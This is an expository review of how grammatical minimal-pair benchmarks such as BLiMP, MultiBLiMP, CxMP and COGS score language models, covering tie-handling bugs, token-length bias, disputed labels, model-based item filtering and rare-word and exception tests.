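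score = 3 + log₁₀(occurrences per million words)

and adds up the scores of the words in a sentence. This system got 66.3% on BLiMP, more than any of the n-gram models or LSTMs in the same study, even though it ignores word order.

Much of that score came from pairs like "Roger has noticed whose rivers?" (acceptable) and "Whose has Roger noticed rivers?" (unacceptable). The frequencies in this table are invented.

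| Word | Occurrences per million | Score |
|---|---|---|
| has | 2,000 | 6.30 |
| whose | 60 | 4.78 |
| Roger | 50 | 4.70 |
| noticed | 40 | 4.60 |
| rivers | 10 | 4.00 |
| **Total** | | **24.38** |

Both sentences contain these five words, so both total 24.38. The contest's 2024 program counted this tie as correct.

Păpușoi and Nisioi found that in 22 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, the two sentences in each pair contain the same words in a different order. Without those 22 paradigms, the word-frequency score fell to 49.8%. The tie fault explains the whole difference, since 22 paradigms at 100% and 45 at 49.8% average 66.3%. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark about rare words, also notes that some BLiMP pairs differ only in word order.

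Păpușoi and Nisioi still conclude that word frequency helps a lot on BLiMP, but their corrected figure suggests the opposite. Word frequency did no better than guessing on the 45 paradigms where it could help, and it cannot help at all on the other 22.

The system would have scored 49.9% overall with half a point for each tie, and 33.4% with no points for ties. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues gave no points for ties, which understates what a baseline can do, while the contest's rule overstates it. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting ties separately. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a newer benchmark for words such as *ever*, does this and reports ties in 2.6% of its Czech pairs and none of its English pairs.

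The fault also distorted comparisons between systems. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 contest, scored 23.6%, 33.7% and 36.4% on its three worst paradigms, while the word-frequency system scored 100% on all three.

The 2025 program still counted ties as correct. To show the effect, Păpușoi and Nisioi built a dummy model that favoured whatever came next in the sentence, right or wrong, so that both sentences in every pair got the same result. The program reported a score of 100% because the calculation returned "not a number" for both sentences, which it treated as a tie. A second version of the model avoided this error and scored 99.69%.

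The program has probably not changed since. The BabyLM (2026) announcement describes this year's evaluation code as building on the 2025 code and mentions no change to how it handles ties. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a French entry, also gives official 2026 scores from the 2025 code. The fault matters most for simple baselines. It should make little difference to ordinary entries, because a trained neural network rarely gives two different sentences exactly the same probability.

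### Sentences with unequal numbers of tokens

Language models split text into *tokens*, which can be whole words or parts of words, so two sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Extra tokens lower a sentence's total probability whether or not it is grammatical.

Suppose one sentence has six tokens and a total log probability of −24, and another has five tokens and a total of −22. The five-token sentence has the higher total, but the six-token sentence has the higher average per token (−4.0 against −4.4). Which method gives the right answer depends on which sentence is acceptable.

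Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, measured both errors. They built a Chinese benchmark of about 35,000 template-generated pairs and deliberately allowed the two sentences in a pair to differ in length. They also tried a compromise that divides the total by the number of tokens raised to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows the accuracy of one model with 160 million parameters, using the square root of the number of tokens for the compromise.

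| Scoring method | Acceptable sentence longer (%) | Same length (%) | Acceptable sentence shorter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 60.8 | 88.2 | 95.6 |
| Average per token | 96.8 | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Total ÷ square root of tokens | 81.6 | 88.2 | 87.6 |

Totals lower scores when the acceptable sentence is longer and raise them when it is shorter, while averages do the reverse. These errors partly cancel in the overall result. Across three models with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), accuracy was 83.4% with totals, 82.6% with averages and 85.3% with the square root.

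Liu and colleagues judge a method by how close it brings the outer columns to the middle one. This assumes that the three groups of pairs are equally hard, but they contain different constructions, so some of the gap could come from a real difference in difficulty. The reversal between the first two rows is better evidence of bias, because it involves the same model and the same sentences.

The best correction also varies by language. For English it was a power between 0.2 and 0.4, and for Dutch it was the full average. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found no systematic link between token counts and which sentences models scored higher. It also warns that dividing by the number of tokens makes a score depend on the tokenizer.

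In BLiMP, 14.4% of pairs have unequal numbers of tokens by Liu and colleagues' count, compared with 55.6% in the Japanese benchmark. Correcting for length could therefore change a model's BLiMP score by at most about 14 points, and probably by much less. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, notes that standard evaluation software still compares totals on BLiMP. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping only pairs with equal numbers of tokens, but this removes some of the test.

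### Odd sentences and mismatched words

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues complain that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences. BLiMP's makers argue that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, but this defence fails when one is odder than the other.

One paradigm labels "All students weren't there noticing some box" acceptable and "There weren't all students noticing some box" unacceptable. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) judged the sentences labelled acceptable in this paradigm very strange and found that many of those labelled unacceptable were fine on another reading. GPT-BERT scored 23.6% on this paradigm, and problems with the items may partly explain the low score.

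Mismatched words can have the same effect. One paradigm tests whether a verb can do without an object, with pairs such as the acceptable "Robert has saluted" and the unacceptable "Robert has gone to". The template treats *gone to* as a single verb, but *go* is much more common than *salute*, and *to* very often follows it. Manna and colleagues used counts from a large collection of American English to estimate the *perplexity* of each ending under a bigram model. Perplexity is higher for less expected words. The acceptable ending had a perplexity of 5,112 and the unacceptable one 83.8.

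A model could know that *go to* needs an object and still get this pair wrong. The fault lowers scores here but would raise them if the acceptable sentences had the more common words.

### Labels that speakers dispute

Many English speakers disagree with the labels on some pairs. In one pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" is labeled acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, but only half of the judges chose the first. Tang and Qu counted this pair among 19 disputed ones, out of the 348 with released human judgments.

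When most judges disagree with one of the benchmark's labels, a model loses points for agreeing with them. A model that always agreed with the majority of judges would score only about 96%. A model that scored 100% would match the labels better than English speakers do.

For current models, disputed labels lower scores slightly. Tang and Qu tested ten open models. Based on their figures, the models averaged 78.1% on all 348 pairs and 80.2% without the 19 disputed pairs, so they must have chosen the labelled sentence in only about 40% of the disputed pairs.

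A disputed label may still be correct. The judges may speak different dialects, both sentences may be partly acceptable, or the instructions may have affected the judges' answers. Tang and Qu also found that judgments were not very stable. When they split the judges into random halves, the two halves' levels of support for the pairs correlated at only 0.54.

### Using language models to check the items

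Benchmark makers can remove disputed pairs once they have identified them, but asking many people about every pair is slow and expensive. Tang and Qu tested whether language models could find the disputed pairs instead. They used the 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, which 12 people had judged.

The validators were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, all commercial models. In the forced-choice version, a validator chose the more natural sentence in each pair and flagged the pair if its choice differed from the label. In the rating version, it rated each sentence separately on a scale of 1 to 5 and flagged the pair unless the intended sentence got the higher rating. The researchers also took a majority vote of the three forced-choice validators.

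The researchers preregistered the study in two phases, fixing the analysis and the conditions for success before each phase produced results. The first phase compared the validators with groups of one, three and five people, and scored each against the remaining judges. These are the results for English.

| Validator | Disputed pairs found (%) | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority (%) |
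|---|---|---|
| One person | 47 | 86.9 |
| Five people | 44 | 93.4 |
| Language models, forced choice | 9–20 | 93.7–95.3 |
| Language models, ratings | 38–52 | 81.2–90.1 |

About 95% of the labels have majority support, so a validator that accepted every label would agree with people about 95% of the time without finding any disputed pairs. The forced-choice validators score higher on agreement than five people do, but that doesn't show they are better at finding disputed pairs.

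The rating validators found more disputed pairs but also flagged many good ones. Single human judges also flagged many good pairs, since the remaining judges accepted about five in six of the pairs that one person flagged. On a measure that combines missed disputed pairs and wrongly flagged good ones, the best validator did slightly better than one person and worse than three. With only 19 disputed pairs, the gap between the best validator and three people could be due to chance. Tang and Qu had defined this result in advance as a "weak pass" for their claim that validators fall short of three people.

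### What happens when the flagged items go

The second phase tested whether the validators' mistakes favour language models. The main filter used Gemini's ratings because Gemini had done best on English in the first phase. Among pairs whose label most people supported, the ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on pairs the filter flagged than on pairs it accepted. All seven validators showed a gap for all ten models.

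Removing every flagged pair raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. The filter therefore removed many items that people found clear but models often got wrong. At most 2 of the 45 pairs of models changed places in the ranking.

Both headline figures combine the two languages and depend mainly on the French data, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs that people supported. The gap for English alone was 15.7 points. The model filter raised the average English score by about two points, as did removing the pairs that people disputed. The evidence that a model filter inflates scores more than a human one comes from Quebec French, where the difference was 3.4 points.

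One French example also has little to do with grammar. It contrasts *matériaux* ("materials") with *médiums* in a sentence about oil, acrylic and watercolour paint. Ninety-two percent of the human judges chose *matériaux*, but all seven validators flagged the pair and only two of the ten models preferred the intended sentence.

Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text. Disagreement from any judge may also just mark a hard pair, so they checked this by using people as filters. Pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder for models, and pairs flagged by a majority of three were 21.7 points harder. Every validator produced a larger gap than one person did, but the gaps for the rating validators, including the main filter, were about the same as for the majority of three. Much of the effect may therefore be ordinary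 difficulty.

In a third preregistered test, on 756 Dutch pairs, the gap was 13.4 points and the rise from filtering was 1.6 points. Only one of the seven validators in this test had a clearly larger gap than a single human rater.

The researchers acknowledge that they had only three datasets with individual judgments, that the models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and that they cannot tell from their data why validators and models make the same errors. They recommend sending flagged pairs to several human judges instead of deleting them. This advice holds even if the pairs are simply hard, because removing hard items from a benchmark makes models look more capable than they are.

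### What an average hides

A score far below 50% on a paradigm means a model consistently scores the wrong sentence higher, and an average over paradigms can hide this. If a model scored 95% on 44 of BLiMP's paradigms and 40% on the other 23, its overall score would be 76%, which looks like fairly good knowledge throughout. GPT-BERT scores about 80% overall, but its results on single paradigms range from 23.6% to 99.6%.

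Manna and colleagues looked for failures of this kind during training. They trained a version of Meta's OPT language model on 100 million words and tested copies saved from step 100 to step 30,800 on all 67 paradigms. For each paradigm they compared the total perplexity of the 1,000 acceptable sentences with that of the 1,000 unacceptable ones.

| Pattern during training | Paradigms |
|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 |
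| Wrong early, right late | 9 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 |

The paper describes the failures as "nearly one-third" of the paradigms, though 24 of 67 is 36%. The model switched to the correct preference on one of the 24 at the very end of training, which leaves 23, or 34%. It never switched from a correct preference to a wrong one. It usually settled on a preference within about the first fifth of training, and the wrong preferences tended to last as long as the correct ones.

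These results need some caution because a few very unexpected sentences can dominate a total of perplexities. Suppose three acceptable sentences have perplexities of 100, 100 and 5,000, and their unacceptable partners have 200, 200 and 1,000. The model gets two of the three pairs right, but this method would count the paradigm as a failure. Perplexity also averages over sentence length, which favours longer sentences such as "Robert has gone to".

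The model was less accurate than even the original 5-gram baseline, so its failures don't show that stronger models fail too. But some of them recur in other models. The list of 23 includes two of GPT-BERT's three worst paradigms, as well as the filler–gap paradigms with a missing object, on which the seven recent models that White and Arase tested did badly.

Manna and colleagues propose that the model behaves like a bigram model early in training and doesn't move beyond what it learned then. One paradigm contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the unacceptable "Patrick is about to talk to". The second sentence is wrong because nothing serves as the object of the last *to*, but *about* follows *is* 649 times as often as *irritating* does. A model that relies on neighbouring words will therefore prefer the wrong sentence. The same explanation fits the filler–gap failures, because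 *that* is much more common than *what* or *who* after the verbs in those sentences.

The researchers sorted the 24 failures by hand. They set aside five where the two sentences were badly matched and five where the model's preference was very weak. Twelve of the remaining 14 fitted the bigram explanation. The researchers made these judgments knowing which paradigms the model had failed, and they had not yet trained a bigram model to check them.

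If the explanation is right, it also weakens the evidence from the model's successes, because the model could have relied on neighbouring words there too. Manna and colleagues judged that these words favoured the correct sentence in all 30 of the early successes they could assess.

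## Results on harder and differently built tests

If a model passes BLiMP by relying on familiar combinations of words, it should do much worse when the combinations are unfamiliar. White and Arase tested this with three rebuilt versions of BLiMP that change only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The common words in these versions occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English. The very rare words occur between once in 6 million words and once in 60 million, which gives sentences such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist".

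Rare words made both sentences in a pair much less probable, but the seven base models scored only 0.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B) to 2.6 points (Gemma-4-31B) lower on the very rare versions than on the common ones.

White and Arase also checked whether pairs of content words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, occur in a large collection of American English. The share of pairs that never occur there is 9% in the original BLiMP and 86% in the very rare version. Average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%, and more than half of that fall came from rebuilding the test with common words. Familiar pairs of content words therefore explain little of the score.

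This change leaves other shortcuts available. White and Arase kept words such as *that*, *what* and *who*, so a model that always prefers *that* to *what* can do so just as easily when the nouns are rare.

The small average loss also hides larger changes in single paradigms. The table gives averages for six of the models.

| Paradigm | Example: acceptable / unacceptable | Common words (%) | Very rare words (%) |
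|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman | 79.9 | 65.8 |
| Which noun a reflexive refers to | A supergirl imagines some widower deceives himself / Some widower imagines a supergirl deceives himself | 65.3 | 55.4 |
| Gender of a reflexive | Katherine can't help herself / himself | 97.4 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | The patients who dislike Kendra negotiate / negotiates | 65.5 | 74.6 |

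Scores fell where the answer depends on a fact about one word. For example, "lolled by the gasman" is wrong because *loll* takes no object, and that fact can't be derived from a general rule. Scores on agreement improved, probably because a rare noun next to the verb interferes less than a common one.

People also have trouble with rare words. White and Arase asked three English speakers to judge 720 pairs. In eight paradigms chosen because models had declined, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. Those figures exclude undecided answers, which rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. In three paradigms where models had held steady, the speakers' accuracy stayed near 98%. Part of the models' decline therefore comes from vocabulary or unclear items, and is weak evidence about their grammar.

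### Words a model has seen once, or never

White and Arase estimated rarity from general word counts, while *LongTail-Swap* uses counts from the training text of the models it tests. It tests 16 models from the BabyLM contest, which come from eight designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million.

A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote pairs of correct sentences around the chosen words, and a program then exchanged those words. "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze" became "The strategists analyzes" and "The strategist analyze". Each word appears in one correct and one incorrect sentence, so a model gains nothing from a general preference for the more common word. There are three tasks:

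- **Meaning:** "The cat is sleeping on the mat" against "The boat is sleeping on the mat".
- **Word form:** "He couldn't sleep last night" against "He couldn't sleeping last night".
- **Agreement**, between a noun and its verb, its determiner or a reflexive pronoun.

| Fall in accuracy from the most common to the rarest words | Meaning | Word form | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on 10 million words | 31.9 points | 19.9 | 12.6 |
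| Models trained on 100 million words | 29.1 points | 17.5 | 7.9 |

The rarest words in the meaning task occurred once in training, while the rarest forms in the other two tasks never occurred. Accuracy still fell least on agreement, and models trained on 100 million words showed no reliable link between a word's frequency and accuracy on agreement. This is good evidence that the models do not learn agreement one noun at a time.

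The models may instead have learned to rely partly on spelling. If a tokenizer splits *strategists* into *strategist* and *s*, a model can use the *s* to identify the plural without having learned the noun. To test this, the researchers trained otherwise similar models that read single characters or whole words. With 10 million words of training, the character model scored 81.8% on the whole benchmark and the word model 72.0%. On BLiMP, the gap was only 3.5 points. Using the final *s* is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar English nouns, and people do it too, but it would fail on *mice* or *children*.

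Llama also filtered the items, and the researchers kept a set of four sentences only if Llama could distinguish the correct sentences from the incorrect ones throughout. Tang and Qu's experiments with model validators suggest that such a filter can remove items that are clear to people but hard for models. The absolute scores may therefore be somewhat too high. The filter does not as easily explain the contrast between agreement and meaning.

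### Pairs made from real sentences

Tests built from templates also don't show whether models would do as well on sentences that people wrote. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a benchmark for Tatar, describes a trade-off: templates produce many sentences but risk unnatural ones, while hand-written pairs and real text give better sentences in smaller numbers. MultiBLiMP avoids part of this problem by altering real sentences automatically. Jumelet and colleagues produced 128,321 pairs this way.

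1. Search Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked how the words relate, for a noun that is the subject of a verb.
2. Check that the language really requires the two to agree.
3. Look up the verb in tables of word forms and replace it with a form that does not agree, such as *walk* for *walks*.
4. Keep at most 100 pairs of each type, favouring unusual combinations of features so that easy sentences do not dominate.

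The second step guards against wrong labels. When a Dutch subject is plural and comes before the verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time. In Turkish the figure is 16.1%, because a singular verb is also correct and is more common. A program that treated the Turkish singular verb as an error would penalise a model for preferring a correct sentence. Jumelet and colleagues dropped the cases where the counts showed no strict agreement but kept uncertain ones. For 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement passed their statistical test, so some labels in those languages could be wrong.

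Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The best two, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, each averaged 90.2% over all languages. In English they scored 99.0% and 98.6%, well above the 88% that OLMo-3-7B gets on BLiMP's subject–verb agreement. The models differ, but real sentences seem to make agreement look easier. BLiMP's templates put misleading nouns before some verbs by design. Real sentences are also more probable, and Jumelet and colleagues found that models distinguish the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence less clearly when the sentence is improbable.

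Tests built from real sentences have their own weakness, because a model may have read the originals in training and prefer them from memory. Taktasheva and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *RuBLiMP*, a Russian benchmark of 45,000 pairs. They took sentences from open text collections, screened out those that language models had probably seen, and altered the rest by rule. The 25 models they tested were sensitive to errors in word forms and agreement, but did worse than people on structural relations, negation, transitivity and tense.

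Models that score high on English in MultiBLiMP do not score as high in every language. On the 60% of languages with the least text on the web, Llama 3 70B averaged 81.1% and Gemma 3 27B 78.3%. In 14 languages, a much smaller model trained only on that language did significantly better than all the others. Misleading nouns between subject and verb also weakened the models' preference for the correct form, although distance alone did not. People make similar errors with phrases like "the key to the cabinets".

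### Three kinds of test in one language

Benchmarks usually differ in language, grammar and method all at once. *BLiMP-RO* allows a cleaner comparison because it reports results for the same models on three sets of Romanian sentence pairs. Linguists wrote the first set by hand, with about ten pairs for each of 50 phenomena, and at least 50 native speakers judged every pair. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the second set from a few examples of the same phenomena, and the researchers kept the 5,942 of 6,000 pairs that all their human annotators accepted. The third set is the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP.

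| System | Hand-written (%) | Machine-written (%) | MultiBLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERT (Romanian only) | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian only) | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| EuroLLM-9B (multilingual) | 82 | 91 | 96 |
| Salamandra-7B (multilingual) | 82 | 90 | 94 |
| GPT-2 trained on 10 million words of video captions | 73 | 72 | 68 |
| Trigram model trained on the same captions | 61 | 58 | 58 |

On the hand-written Romanian pairs, people chose the intended sentence 96% of the time, and two of the four large models scored 14 points lower. This gap doesn't show on MultiBLiMP, where all four models had similar, near-perfect scores for Romanian.

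MultiBLiMP is easier largely because it covers only agreement. RoGPT2 scores 95.5% and RoBERT 97.6% on the agreement pairs in *BLiMP-RO*, most of which are machine-written. Both models score almost the same on MultiBLiMP, so the source of the sentences makes little difference to these two models' scores when the grammar tested is the same.

That explanation does not explain the gap between the hand-written and machine-written sets, because both cover the same phenomena. EuroLLM scores 9 points higher on the machine-written pairs, and Salamandra scores 8 points higher. Faulty items cannot be the reason, since people accepted nearly all the items. Claude's sentences may resemble the text that other large models were trained on. The small GPT-2, trained only on captions of children's videos, gains nothing, which is consistent with this. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and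 the hand-written pairs may include more difficult cases.

Some of the shortfall also comes from the scoring method. The table uses SLOR, which corrects for sentence length and rare words. With plain log probability, RoGPT2 scores 93.9% on the hand-written pairs instead of 90.4%.

Some failures are too large for any of this to explain. One rule forbids moving a question word out of an adverbial clause, as in the English "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" People chose the right Romanian sentence 99.4% of the time. On the hand-written and machine-written pairs combined, RoBERT scored 76.8% and RoGPT2 scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing. As with the linguists' sentences in LI-Adger, experts used their knowledge of what is difficult to find a gap that a large automatic test of agreement could not reveal.

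### Rules with little evidence in the input

The rule for forming questions is one of several that linguists use in the poverty of the stimulus argument. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects four such cases in a benchmark called PoSH-Bench, which has nine sets of 500 template-generated pairs. Every word is among the 3,000 most common in both a child-oriented collection and Wikipedia, so rare vocabulary should not be an obstacle.

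The researchers then trained small transformers on 10 to 100 million words, roughly the range from a young child's exposure to language to an adolescent's. Most of the text in all but the largest set was transcribed speech. For one series of models, they removed sentences from the training text that directly demonstrate the rules, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?"

| Rule | Example: acceptable / unacceptable | 10M words, direct evidence removed | 50M words, direct evidence removed | 100M words, nothing removed | GPT-2 |
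|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? / Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

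*Accuracy in per cent. "Islands" are phrases that a question word cannot move out of. The last rule stops "want to" from shortening when the question is about who will laugh.*

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four rules from 10 million words without direct examples, since every score in the first column is significantly above 50%. But beating chance is a low standard. On question formation, their transformers scored between 51.9% and 61.0% across all the training sets, while their 5-gram models scored between 47.0% and 60.7%. Training on more text did not help the transformers. These results show little sign that the transformers learned the rule, which children follow before they are five.

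Binding gives better evidence. The 5-gram models stayed below 50% in every condition, while the transformers improved steadily with more child-oriented text. However, a model could get the examples that Yang and colleagues print, "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", right by matching the pronoun to the nearest noun before it.

The *wanna* result depends on the kind of text a model was trained on. Models trained on Wikipedia did badly, as did GPT-2, probably because *wanna* is rare in formal writing. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models relied instead on how well a question word suits a verb. GPT-2's score of 43.6% therefore reflects its training text more than any general weakness in grammar.

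PoSH-Bench results also show how much a score depends on the templates. When Yang and colleagues compared it with BLiMP, Zorro and a third benchmark, models did better on islands in PoSH-Bench than in any of the others, and worse on binding. The researchers attribute these differences to templates and vocabulary. Scores rose similarly with more training text on all four benchmarks, so the trend is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The researchers also tried three training changes meant to make models learn more like children, such as training first on nested brackets. These changes raised scores on broad grammar tests but did not reliably help on PoSH-Bench.

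Current systems can do well on this benchmark. To check that the items were sound, Yang and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.4, a commercial model trained on vastly more text. It scored over 90% on all nine sets and over 95% on seven of them.

### Exceptions to the rules

Islands have exceptions, and these make a harder test. English does not allow "What did Kim leave the room without reading?", because *what* has moved out of an adverbial phrase, but it does allow "What did Kim file without reading?" In the second sentence, *what* is the object of both *file* and *reading*, and the gap after *file* makes the gap after *reading* acceptable. Linguists call the gap after *reading* a *parasitic gap*. In *across-the-board movement*, as in "What did Kim buy and Lee sell?", the question word similarly belongs to both halves of the sentence.

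Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) generated sentences of both kinds for *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, a response to researchers who had found that neural networks learn the basic facts about question words and islands. One of their contrasts is between "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which is grammatical, and the same sentence with *you* after *annoy*, which is not. A model that matches each *who* with only one gap will match it with the gap after *talking to* and wrongly predict an object after *annoy*. Such a model could still pass many ordinary filler–gap tests.

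Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not handle these sentences adequately. When the researchers added examples of the two constructions to the training text, one of the models improved considerably. That model could evidently represent the pattern, so it probably failed at first for lack of examples. Lan, Chemla and Katzir see this as tentative support for the view that children bring some knowledge of their own to language learning. The result also means that a high score on a rule's standard cases does not rule out failure on its exceptions.

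### From form to meaning

All these tests ask for a choice between a good sentence and a bad one. A speaker also knows what a construction means. In "Nancy left Gianna with a receipt", the grammar identifies Nancy as the giver. Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, built a test of this knowledge with 43,000 items covering nine constructions. GPT-5 filled in the templates, and each item adds a second sentence that is either plausible or implausible:

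- Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. The one who provided the receipt is Nancy. (plausible)
- Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. The one who provided the receipt is Gianna. (implausible)

Other versions swap the two names or ask who received the receipt. A model that always picks the first name, or always picks Gianna, gets only half of the versions right.

GPT-2-medium scored 53.7% on this benchmark, whereas every size of GPT-2 scored about 84% on BLiMP. The BabyLM models also scored near chance. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some constructions, while GPT-5 interpreted most of them correctly. GPT-5 had some advantages, however. It had written the sentences, and it answered a direct question, whereas Oba and Sugawara scored the open models by probability.

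They also followed two versions of the open model OLMo 2 through training. The models' BLiMP scores reached about 80% after some 50 billion tokens and then rose by only one or two points, while their CxMP scores kept improving until training ended at 4 to 5 trillion tokens. A model can therefore keep learning about English constructions after its BLiMP score levels off.

Early in training, the model answered more or less at random. It then developed fixed preferences, such as favouring whichever noun usually goes with a verb, so it did well on one version of an item and badly on its mirror image. Later these preferences weakened. An average over both versions would be near chance in the first two stages, hiding the difference between them.

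Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones to see how much the models relied on particular words. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B dropped sharply, to just above chance. Earlier experiments had shown that people can get some meaning from a sentence like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax," but Oba and Sugawara report no human results for their own invented-word items, so how large the gap is between people and models is unknown. Invented words also break into unfamiliar tokens, which may lower the accuracy of a model that does understand the construction.

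One of the nine constructions, which contrasts "kicked the ball" with "kicked at the ball", is a poor test for people as well as models. "Kicked at the ball" leaves open whether the foot made contact. When three people answered each item, the majority gave the intended answer for only 67.9% of these items, compared with at least 97% for each of the other constructions.

Whether low scores on CxMP count against a model's grammar depends on how grammar is defined. A linguist who treats syntax as separate from meaning can say that the model knows the grammar but has not yet learned to interpret it. In Construction Grammar, the theory behind the benchmark, a construction is a pairing of form and meaning, so a model that has learned only the form has not fully learned the construction.

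### Producing and analysing new forms

Judging sentences is also easier than producing them. To write a sentence, a model has to choose each word from its whole vocabulary, and one bad choice can spoil the rest. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) compared the two abilities in models trained on altered English. The models' BLiMP scores declined gradually, while the damage was clearer in the text they generated. A model with a moderate BLiMP score can therefore still write text with obvious problems.

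A simple generator can produce a hard test. Finnish builds long words by adding a series of endings to a stem, so *talo* ("house") gives *taloissani* ("in my houses"). A finite-state device can produce every such form because the endings come in a fixed order and do not nest. In *LLMs' Morphological Analyses of Complex FST-Generated Finnish Words*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2024) generated complex noun forms with a *finite-state transducer*, a finite-state device that writes output as it reads. They chose forms that were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training text, then had models identify each form's grammatical features.

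GPT-4 Turbo had some difficulty with the task and GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled. Llama 2 70B and Poro 34B, a model built for Finnish and English, failed almost completely. These systems are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. A model could also score low because it has trouble with grammatical terms, just as a person can use *taloissani* correctly without being able to name its case. But the design is still useful, because new combinations made the words hard and a finite-state generator can produce many of them. BLiMP's weaknesses come from its templates and contrasts, not from being generated by a simple program.

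### COGS, a test that erred in both directions

Changing a test can raise scores as well as lower them, and changes to a benchmark called COGS have done both. Kim and Linzen (2020) generated its sentences from a small grammar and paired each with a *logical form*, a formula that shows who did what to whom. A model has to produce the formula from the sentence. The training set deliberately limits where some words appear. *Hedgehog*, for example, occurs as a subject in "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never as an object. The test then includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". A model that has learned how objects work in general should produce the correct formula for this sentence.

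Models trained only on COGS scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text did much better, which suggested that they had learned to combine words by rule.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) pointed out that such models had already met hedgehogs as objects in ordinary text, so the combination was not new to them. They replaced the restricted words with invented ones and retested T5, a pretrained model from Google. Its scores fell, which showed that exposure to the words had inflated the original results. The scores fell further when the replacements were entirely new symbols, and this drop was larger the more text T5 had seen in its earlier training.

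In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) found the opposite fault in COGS. The formulas in COGS label each person or thing with the position of its word in the sentence. Longer sentences therefore require position numbers that a model never had to write in training, so the model can fail even if it has understood the sentence. The formulas also contain redundant symbols. When the researchers rewrote the formulas in an equivalent form and removed difficulties unrelated to meaning, even simple baseline models began to succeed on sentences that had seemed impossible for them.

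These two errors affect different parts of COGS, so they do not cancel out. Prior exposure to the words raised scores only for pretrained models, most of all on familiar words in new positions. The numbering lowered scores for any model, mainly on long and deeply nested sentences. A pretrained model could therefore score too high on one part and too low on another, and its average would not measure either ability.

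## Probabilities, direct questions and human judgments

Minimal-pair tests infer what a model knows about grammar from the probabilities it assigns, but a sentence can be grammatical and still very improbable. Better test items cannot answer this objection, because it applies to the measure itself. The standard example, from Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures*, is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Hardly anyone would have said this before Chomsky made it famous, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical and reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky predicted that if someone ranked all word sequences of a given length by how closely they resemble English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would turn up throughout the list.

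An ungrammatical sentence can also be fairly likely. Wang and colleagues point out that people are almost certainly more likely to say "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than a long but grammatical sentence about a key being too rusty to go into its lock.

People can tell a sentence that breaks a rule from one that is merely unlikely. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir called this distinction "entirely foreign" to language models. If Katzir is right, BLiMP doesn't measure knowledge of grammar, however good its sentences are.

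### A message and a chance of error

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree that probability and grammaticality are different things, but argue that a well-matched pair can still separate them. In their account, a speaker starts with a message m and then either puts it into words correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

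P(s) = Σ P(m) × P(g | m) × P(s | m, g), for every message m and both values of g

A few assumptions make this simpler. Each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" count as different messages. Speakers make errors with a small probability ε, which is about the same for every message, and each error is one of K possible ones. For a correct sentence and for a sentence with one error, the formula then reduces to roughly

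P(correct sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(sentence with one error) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m)

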